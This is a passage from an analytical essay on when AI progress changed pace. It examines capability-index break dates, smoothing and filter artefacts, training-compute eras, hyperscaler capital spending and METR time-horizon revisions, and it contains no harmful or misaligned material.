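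This argument was a useful warning to analysts who had treated the two measures as independent evidence. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, for example, uses the ECI as a sanity check because METR's tasks cover only coding. Still, an uneven scale can't explain everything, for two reasons.

Epoch AI used a forecasting test to find a speed-up on three of its four measures. It fitted each candidate curve to the early part of a series, measured the curve's errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison covered forecasts up to six months ahead. An index with uneven units can still be forecast well, so an analyst who only wants to know where the index will stand in six months can build the speed-up into a forecast without settling what capability is. But good forecasts can't rule out that the speed-up is an artefact of a lasting change in the capability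 tests, because the effect of such a change would also be predictable.

The other test is agreement across scales and across developers. A real industry-wide speed-up would appear at about the same time for every developer, whereas an artefact of the scale would appear when each developer's models reached a particular score. If points above 128 were too easy to gain, for example, each developer's models would seem to accelerate as they passed 128. Meta's models passed it in July 2024 and then slowed down. This is only weak evidence against an artefact, because a single disappointing release could hide the effect, but comparing many developers in this way would be a real test. Another would be to recompute the index for each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release. If the break remained, changes in the benchmarks would be a much less likely cause.

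Splitting a capability index into more dimensions still leaves the dates uncertain. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* divides the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic skills and older question-answering tests, and estimates when AI passes various groups of people on each. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which moved those dates by a few months to years.

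### Saturated tests and revised scores

A single benchmark can produce both a false speed-up and a false slowdown. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). ARC-AGI separates models much more sharply. The table uses Epoch AI's formula to extend the comparison.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
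|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Each row is 10 ECI points above the last, so capability rises steadily, but the ARC-AGI score rises by 21, 47, 24 and 3 percentage points. A break test on those scores would find a speed-up near 140 and a slowdown somewhere after 150. If capability grows by 14 ECI points a year, the expected score goes from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. A sudden leap on one test may therefore mean only that the test covers a narrow range of capability.

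Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so any long series has to join old tests to new ones. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but saturation is still a problem at the top of the scale. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At that level, the index's formula predicts scores of more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML, so most of the information about such a model has to come from harder benchmarks.

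Old scores can also change when tests are joined in this way. The ECI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new data can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier note on the speed-up and 153.1 in its later table. Changes to the statistical method can move scores too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the ECI with better-justified margins of error.

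GPT-4's score matters most for dating the break because GPT-4 begins the frontier series. Its score is 125.8 in Epoch AI's earlier note, while Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives 122 for March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, is fixed at 130. The frontier therefore rose by 3.3 points a year between the two models on the first figure and by 6.3 on the second. The later pace was 14 points a year, so the rate of progress quadrupled on the first figure and roughly doubled on the second.

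The lower figure may come from a different version of GPT-4 rather than from a revision. Epoch AI's table lists two versions, at 126.2 for March 2023 and 121.9 for June, which are easy to confuse. Even so, the 90% interval for the March version runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the data allow either slope. An analyst should save the edition of the index used to date a break and rerun the test on later editions. Surveys need the same care because a new question can create a jump by itself, as happened with the US Census Bureau's question on AI use.

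### What smoothing does to a kink

Analysts smooth noisy series to make a change easier to see, but smoothing also moves or blurs it. Suppose the slope of an index is 8 points a year until time 0 and 15 afterwards. A trailing twelve-month average at time t, in years, covers the period from t − 1 to t. During the first year after the break, a fraction t of that window lies after the break, so the average slope is

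8(1 − t) + 15t = 8 + 7t.

It takes six months after the break to reach 11.5, halfway between the old and new slopes, and a full year to reach 15. Year-on-year growth has the same delay because it averages the slope over twelve months.

A centred average covers six months on either side of each date. Its slope is 8 + 7(t + ½) from six months before the break to six months after, where t is the number of years since the break. The midpoint of the change in slope falls on the right date, but the line starts to turn six months too early. An analyst looking for the first sign of a change might attribute it to something that happened before the real cause.

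| Months from the break | True slope | Trailing average | Centred average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| −3 | 8 | 8 | 9.75 |
| 0 | changes | 8 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 9.75 | 13.25 |
| 6 | 15 | 11.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Smoothing also makes the tests from the previous section less reliable. Two neighbouring twelve-month averages share eleven months of data, which adds autocorrelation and raises the risk of false breaks. It is safer to estimate the date from the unsmoothed data and use the smoothed data only for the chart.

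A centred average has another drawback: it needs future data, so it stops six months before the series does. More elaborate two-sided filters continue to the last observation, but they have to rely more heavily on the past there. The best known in economics is the Hodrick-Prescott filter. It chooses a trend τ that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ·Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in the slope of the trend. A larger λ gives a smoother line, and economists usually set it to 1,600 for quarterly data. An observation in the middle of a long series has about 6% of the weight in the trend for its own quarter, compared with about 20% for an observation at the end.

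When the filter is applied to quarterly, noise-free readings of the same index, the trend's slope is already about 10 points a year one year before the break and about 13 one year after it. Those figures assume many years of data on both sides of the break. If the series stops one year after the break, the estimated slope for the latest quarter is only about 9. Later data will raise that quarter's estimate to about 13, even though the index itself has not been revised. This end-point problem is worst for the period that matters when dating a recent transition.

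The econometrician James Hamilton made a broader case against the filter in 2018, in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*. Many economic series are close to random walks, and when Hamilton applied the filter to such series, it created regular, predictable cycles in the deviations from trend. He also found that the values of λ estimated from the data were usually very far from the conventional one. Instead, he proposed predicting each quarterly value from the four most recent values available two years earlier, and treating the prediction error as the temporary part of the series.

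Hamilton's method doesn't use future data, but it registers a break late. For a series close to a random walk, its prediction error is roughly the change over two years minus the average two-year change, so a break in slope takes two years to show up in full. Half of it appears after one year.

Robert Hodrick, one of the filter's two namesakes, replied in 2020 with simulations. Hamilton's method did better on simple artificial series, such as random walks, while the Hodrick-Prescott filter did better on series with a slowly changing growth rate and a distinct cycle. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman of the Bank for International Settlements found no alternative that did better than the Hodrick-Prescott filter at measuring when credit has grown unusually fast, which helps to predict banking crises. The choice therefore depends on the series and on what the analyst wants to predict. For dating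 a sharp break, neither method is a good substitute for a model that allows the slope to change at one date.

### Jolts and third derivatives

Some claims about AI go beyond a change in slope. They hold that acceleration is itself increasing, which means looking at a third derivative. Measurement error makes this very hard. The first difference of a series subtracts one reading from the next. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ². Each further round of differencing adds more noise:

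| Difference | Weights on the readings | Error variance | Typical error if each reading is off by 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.5 |
| Second | 1, −2, 1 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 4.4 |
| Third | 1, −3, 3, −1 | 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20 | 8.0 |

If growth speeds up from 8 to 15 points a year, the quarterly gain rises from 2 points to 3.75. This is a lasting rise of 1.75 in the first differences, a single value of 1.75 in the second, and +1.75 followed by −1.75 in the third, where the two values cancel out. The signal gets no larger, but by the third difference the typical error is more than four times that of a single reading. Errors in real ECI scores are correlated because models share benchmarks, which would reduce the noise somewhat, but not enough to make a third difference readable.

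Analysts can estimate a third derivative by fitting a smooth curve over a long period. With evenly spaced readings, halving the period makes the error in the third derivative eleven times as large, compared with 2.8 times for the slope. Analysts therefore need a long period, which makes the date of the transition less precise.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes this kind of test for AI. It calls a positive third derivative of capability, C‴ > 0, a "jolt", and measures its size as J = C‴/C. An ordinary exponential produces a sustained jolt, although the paper presents one as a sign of growth beyond the ordinary exponential kind. If C = eᵏᵗ with k > 0, then C‴ = k³eᵏᵗ, which is always positive, and J is constant at k³.

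The third derivative can be positive even while progress is slowing. If a benchmark score follows an S-curve, its third derivative is positive below about 21% and again above about 79%, where the gains shrink more and more gradually. Orban recommends analysing benchmarks before they saturate, which would avoid the second case but not the first. The result also depends on the scale. If the ECI rises by a steady 14 points a year, its third derivative is zero, but the matching time horizons grow exponentially, so their third derivative is positive. The same models would therefore show a jolt in time horizon but not in the ECI.

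Orban acknowledges that a jolt doesn't guarantee shorter doubling times. A more direct test is whether the second derivative of ln C is positive, because the doubling time of C shrinks exactly when the slope of ln C increases. The second derivative is also noisy, but it multiplies the error variance by 6 instead of 20.

The paper tests its detection method on simulated series that grow exponentially, along an S-curve or with a jolt. The method smooths each series, estimates the derivatives and searches for a pattern that is large and lasts long enough. The method detected 95% of the jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarms in 5% and 15% of the series without a jolt. If one series in ten contained a jolt, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct at low noise, but only 39% at high noise.

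These rates also apply only to artificial series whose form Orban chose, whereas real capability data have irregular release dates and changing tests. Orban says his hypothesis still needs suitable long-term data. He recommends benchmarks with at least five years of results, and the ECI's frontier series begins in March 2023.

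## When did growth in AI computing power and investment change pace?

Estimates of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, go back to the 1950s. But analysts have dated the main change in its growth rate to both 2010 and 2012, and they are unsure whether the very large models of 2015–16 mark another.

### The break of 2010–2012

The 2012 date comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero in 2017. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within 10%. Compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew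 more than 300,000-fold over the period. At the Moore's law pace of doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

OpenAI's original chart started in 2012, so it couldn't show whether growth changed pace that year. The evidence for a change came in a later addendum, in which OpenAI added systems from as early as 1959 and found that computing power had doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI chose to split the data at about 2012 rather than estimate the break date from them, and noted that few researchers had trained models on GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once) before then. The estimates for the older systems are also cruder. OpenAI aimed to get them within a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two or three for the later ones.

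In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute had a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010 and just under six months afterwards. The 95% intervals, 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months, are far apart, so there is little doubt that the growth rate changed.

The date is less certain. Moving the split from 2010 to 2012 changed the researchers' estimate of the earlier doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months, and of the later one from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Only seven of their systems date from 2010 and 2011, too few to decide between the two years. They chose 2010 on historical grounds. By then researchers were already training large models on GPUs, a few deep neural networks were beating older methods, and speech recognition was beginning to switch to deep learning.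 Whichever split they use, their fitted lines cross in about 2008 or 2009. This estimate is rough because the paper's figures are rounded, but it suggests that growth had sped up before AlexNet.

### Very large models from late 2015

Sevilla and colleagues also noticed a group of models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. The group begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in late 2015.

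| Study | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | older results | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

The computing power used to train regular models doubled every five to six months both before and after 2016. So the change in 2015–16 was a jump in the amount of computing power used by a few well-funded projects, and the growth rate of the field as a whole did not change at that time. After the jump, computing power grew more slowly for the large models than for the regular ones, but there are so few large models that the difference may be noise.

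Whether the large models are a separate group is a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them by eye, then set a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute of systems published around the same time, which reproduced their choice. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the number of large models from 20 to 32 but lengthens the doubling time of their compute only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate is therefore fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but the researchers say they are not confident that the large models are a separate group.

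### Why the two studies disagree

Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth than OpenAI only when their series continued to 2022. When they limited their data to OpenAI's period, which left 31 systems, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so their larger sample does not explain the difference. Their trend line for 2012–2017 ends at about 10²¹ operations, while a separate line for the following years starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Each line is steeper than a single line through the whole period. A few very large game-playing systems near the end of OpenAI's series had raised the end of its trend.

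OpenAI chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", so its series tracks the systems that used the most compute in each period. Sevilla and colleagues also included systems for other reasons, such as having more than 1,000 citations or making an important advance in performance, and used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards. They excluded five systems that used unusually little compute, many of them in new areas such as poker, and kept those that used unusually large amounts but analysed them separately.

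Tracking only the largest models can even make the speed-up look like a slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. A series limited to the largest models would have shown growth stalling after 2017, while the compute used by regular models was still doubling every few months.

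### Growth since 2020

Training compute has kept growing at roughly the pace it reached after 2010. A doubling time of 5.7 months equals 4.3-fold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold a year since 2020 for the top language models, with a 90% interval of four to six. The higher rate covers a narrower group of models, so it isn't evidence of a speed-up. None of these estimates includes a break after 2020.

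Analysts measure the capacity of the chips and data centres behind those models in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Series | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train top language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Total stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
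| New AI chips sold each quarter | about 6-fold, then 2.5-fold | 2023, then since 2024 |

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100 equivalents. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for Epoch AI's figure for the growth rate of the chip stock.

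Sales of new chips are the only series here whose growth clearly changed pace after 2020, and it slowed. The slowdown followed a surge in sales of Nvidia's H100-class chips. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 32,000 sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 a year later, when they made up about four-fifths of the new capacity listed. This pattern looks more like a one-time jump in the level of sales than a lasting change in their growth rate. But the table begins only in 2022, so it can't show how fast sales normally grew before then.

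The table's January 2026 edition covers chips from AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the first quarter of 2024, when they account for a quarter of new capacity. A break test on the total would detect their addition as a jump in level. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will gradually slow towards that rate.

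The growth rate also depends on the kind of work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A single developer's computing power can also grow faster than the total if that developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have done this, helped by rapid growth in revenue and funding. A break in one developer's growth trend may therefore be unrelated to the supply of chips.

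### Why training runs have become a weaker indicator

Both of OpenAI's estimation methods require details that leading developers now often keep secret, such as model size or the number of chips. When developers stop reporting these details, an old record stays at the top of the chart and growth seems to stall. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sevilla and colleagues had already suggested undisclosed models as one possible reason for the slower growth of large models after 2016.

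Analysts can fill the gaps with estimates, but errors in those estimates can shift the estimated date of a break. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the record for training compute from Epoch AI's data and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models may change. If growth rose from fivefold to tenfold a year, and analysts overestimated every later run by a factor of two, they would date the break a year too early.

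Even with full disclosure, training compute would be an imperfect measure of capability, because a single training run now accounts for less of what makes a model capable than it used to. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, partly because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning after the initial training. It would therefore be missing from a chart of record training runs despite setting a new record for capability.

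The data of Sevilla and colleagues cover only the final training run, but developers also spend heavily on experiments. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development. The data also exclude inference, the compute that finished models use to answer requests. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. More inference can improve a model's answers without new training. Training compute data would not capture that gain or the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

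A slowdown in one of these uses could also be mistaken for a slowdown in total compute. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute will then slow unless they add chips faster, even if growth in total compute does not. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years.

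### Capital spending as a substitute

Listed companies have to report capital spending every quarter, so the series has no comparable gap in disclosure. Capital spending covers lasting assets such as buildings and servers, and counts directly towards GDP. Most AI analysts follow Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and some add Oracle.

No single source gives a consistent yearly series. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, has rough figures back to 2015. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives totals that include Oracle. For 2026, Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters count of actual spending, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the companies' forecasts.

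| Year | Spending, $ billion | Includes Oracle? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24 | no | Voronoi |
| 2020 | 94 | no | Voronoi |
| 2022 | 158 | yes | Compare the Cloud |
| 2024 | 224 | no | Voronoi |
| 2025 | 411 | yes | Compare the Cloud |
| 2026, January to September | 557 | yes | Financial Express |
| 2026, full-year forecasts | 720–740 | no | Fitzgerald |

Spending grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, it would have risen from its 2022 level to roughly $275 billion in 2024, $360 billion in 2025 and $475 billion in 2026. Actual spending was still below this trend in 2024, even after allowing for Oracle, which the figure omits, and was only 14% above it in 2025. By September 2026, however, the five companies had already spent more than the trend implies for the whole year. This is a slope change, but spending did not pass its old trend until about 2025 because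 it had first fallen below it.

Analysts usually date the change earlier. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, says spending has grown sharply since OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds growth of 70% a year since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But Epoch AI fits that curve only to data after the second quarter of 2023, so it assumes a starting point and doesn't test for a break there. The date also depends on how spending is defined. If growth rose from 32% to 70% a year, a 10% mismatch between the definitions used for the earlier and later figures would move the point where the two trends cross by more than four months.

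Capital spending grew at a close to steady exponential rate from mid-2023 to early 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found growth of 72% both in the second quarter of 2025 and over the four quarters up to then. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and Bogaart and colleagues report that they actually spent $156.1 billion.

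Capital spending in the latest quarter was above the trend. At 70% growth a year, Epoch AI's projection would reach about $202 billion by the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) counts $230.4 billion for the five companies in their most recent quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald finds 84% growth for the four companies other than Oracle, but includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that companies record much like purchases. PYMNTS appears to count only direct spending, which rises when a company switches from leasing to buying, even if it gets no more computing power.

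One strong quarter doesn't establish a second slope change, because the timing of deliveries can move billions of dollars between quarters. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries from outside suppliers. The series also includes spending unrelated to AI and omits some AI spending. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. SpaceX, which owns Colossus, is outside the group but plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

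Capital spending is a better guide to how fast chip capacity has grown than to when that growth changed pace. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combined with 70% annual growth in spending, this implies that new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as in the chip data. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in new computing power could therefore speed up in a year when growth in spending did not.

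The companies can no longer pay for this growth from their own income. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $14 billion more on capital investment than their businesses generated in cash, the first shortfall since 2011. The pace of spending now depends partly on lenders and shareholders, so a change in financial markets could cause a future break in this series even without a change in AI.

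## When did measured AI capability speed up?

The trend in training compute has no known break after 2020, but the best models' test scores began to rise faster in 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024. Its follow-up study in April 2026 found that dividing models into two kinds fits the scores better than dividing them by date. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but METR has since revised its estimate of the speedup both up and down.

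### The fitted break of April 2024

For the December analysis, Epoch AI computed ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted a kinked line to these records, trying 5,000 possible break dates.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
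| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The evidence for a change in slope is moderate. The kinked line has a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single straight line. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the observed records are roughly six times as probable under the kinked line as under the straight one. The BIC favoured the kinked line in about 80% of 2,000 random resamples of the records. The published figures imply that the straight line explains about 94% of the variation and the kinked line 96.5%.

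The date is less certain than the speed-up. The interval for the date covers 17 months, starting three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only six of the 17 records came before the estimated break, and four of those six date from December 2021 to March 2022, when models had been tested on few of the benchmarks in the index. GPT-3.5, for example, scores 118.6 with an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change much when models from before 2023 are excluded, but then only a few records define the old trend. The interval for the date also appears to leave out measurement error, because the procedure resamples models and not their scores. Including that error would make the interval wider.

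Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and estimated a break in October 2024, after which growth was 40% faster. For both measures, it compared a line with a break only with a straight line, and left smooth curves for later work.

### Two kinds of model

The April 2026 study made that comparison. Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests that range from school competitions to FrontierMath, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It prepared each measure in four ways:

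- only the models that set a record on release
- only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- a daily series that carries each record forward until the next
- a daily series that draws a sloping line from each record to the next

The eight candidate curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional break, and five curves that steepen smoothly. The steepest of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI ranked the curves with the six-month forecasting test described earlier. For the ECI, the test began with data up to June 2024.

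On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, the two separate lines gave the best predictions. To test this ranking, Epoch AI repeated the comparison after removing single models, or a tenth of a daily series at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several smooth curves met this criterion on each measure.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up there because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the result is weak evidence against a general speed-up, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The first period used to fit the trends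 also runs to January 2025, after OpenAI had released o1, so the test doesn't show whether a trend fitted only to earlier models would have underestimated the reasoning models' scores.

If the two-line account is right, a new kind of model appeared that started from a higher level and improved faster, but progress in general did not change pace on any one day. The frontier switched to the new line when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. In its update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the reasoning line at 137.3 on that day and the other line at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older models' rate of 6 points a year.

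Whether a model counts as a "reasoning model" partly reflects when it was released. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer and more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and Epoch AI does not separate these changes. In its update, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, as a reasoning model. The non-reasoning line therefore ends there, and we can't tell whether progress in models without the new training would have sped up later anyway.

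### METR's doubling times

METR's results are a second source of evidence, and they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated how quickly time horizons double, using trends that start in different years. Brackets show METR's published 95% intervals.

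| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend is faster when measured from later starting years, with either set of tasks. This is evidence that progress sped up, but it does not show when, because a gradual speed-up would produce the same pattern as a sudden one.

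The new tasks also made the measured speed-up larger without any new models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall. The October 2024 break that Epoch AI found is based on the old scores.

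A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR (2026) found that its software had been penalising steep success-rate curves, which made every fitted curve too flat and raised the estimated 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

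Other reasonable choices matter more, especially for the strongest models. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Much of the gap comes from five long research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Mistakes on easy tasks can raise a model's horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's estimates of how long people need for the tasks are also noisy. Adjusting for this noise and leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR is very unsure about the size of the adjustment.

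These problems become worse near the top of the scale. A time horizon can be estimated well only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks, and the set contains none that takes a person more than 30 hours. People have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated in a February progress report. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

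Even below 16 hours, a single score is weak evidence of how fast the horizon is growing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A doubling time of 196 days would have raised that to about 3.4 hours a year later, and one of 89 days to about 15 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 narrowly excludes the slower trend, but it allows progress well behind or well ahead of the faster one, so we can't tell from this score whether growth had sped up again by early 2026.

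### Why the break seems to come before its cause

The estimated ECI break came before the first reasoning models, and even its 90% interval ends about three weeks too early for them to have caused it. METR's break of October 2024 is much more consistent with reasoning models being the cause.

The method could account for much of the gap. The December analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump in level. If the later two-line account is correct, the frontier jumped by 4.7 points in September 2024 and then grew 7.8 points a year faster than before. The second line, extended backwards, meets the first 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A model that allows only a change in slope would therefore tend to put the break several months before the jump, so an estimate of April 2024 is about what we would expect if the cause arrived in September.

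However, the older kind of model seems to have sped up too. In the table behind its update, Epoch AI lists these records for non-reasoning models:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 |
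| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months. The average of 6 points a year combines a near standstill with a later rate of about 11 points a year. The faster period began before o1-preview came out, so released reasoning models can't have caused all of the speedup.

METR's data also show that time horizons grew little between March 2023 and May 2024. On the new tasks, METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached an hour in February 2025.

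The 2024 speed-up may therefore be partly a recovery. GPT-4 could have been so far ahead of its time that other developers needed a year to match it, after which the frontier returned to its long-run path. GPT-4's uncertain ECI score could also be too high. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly warns in its investigation of Anthropic that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration it found at the company.

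Both measures rose past the old trend line, where a recovery alone should have ended. If the ECI had risen by 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 onwards, the record would have been about 153 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. If time horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4 onwards, they would have reached about two and a half hours in February 2026. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are 12 hours, or a little over 5 hours with the most cautious adjustments described above. The gap between two and a half and 5 hours is not conclusive by itself, because METR says the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

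The most plausible account combines these explanations. Frontier capability barely improved in the year after GPT-4, ordinary models began to improve quickly in the spring of 2024, and reasoning models brought a jump in September and faster improvement afterwards. With so few records in 2024, a single estimated date can't separate these events. We can be fairly confident that progress was faster after September 2024 than before April. Any estimate of how much of the change occurred between those months depends on a few models whose scores differ by less than their margins of error.

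### A possible S-curve

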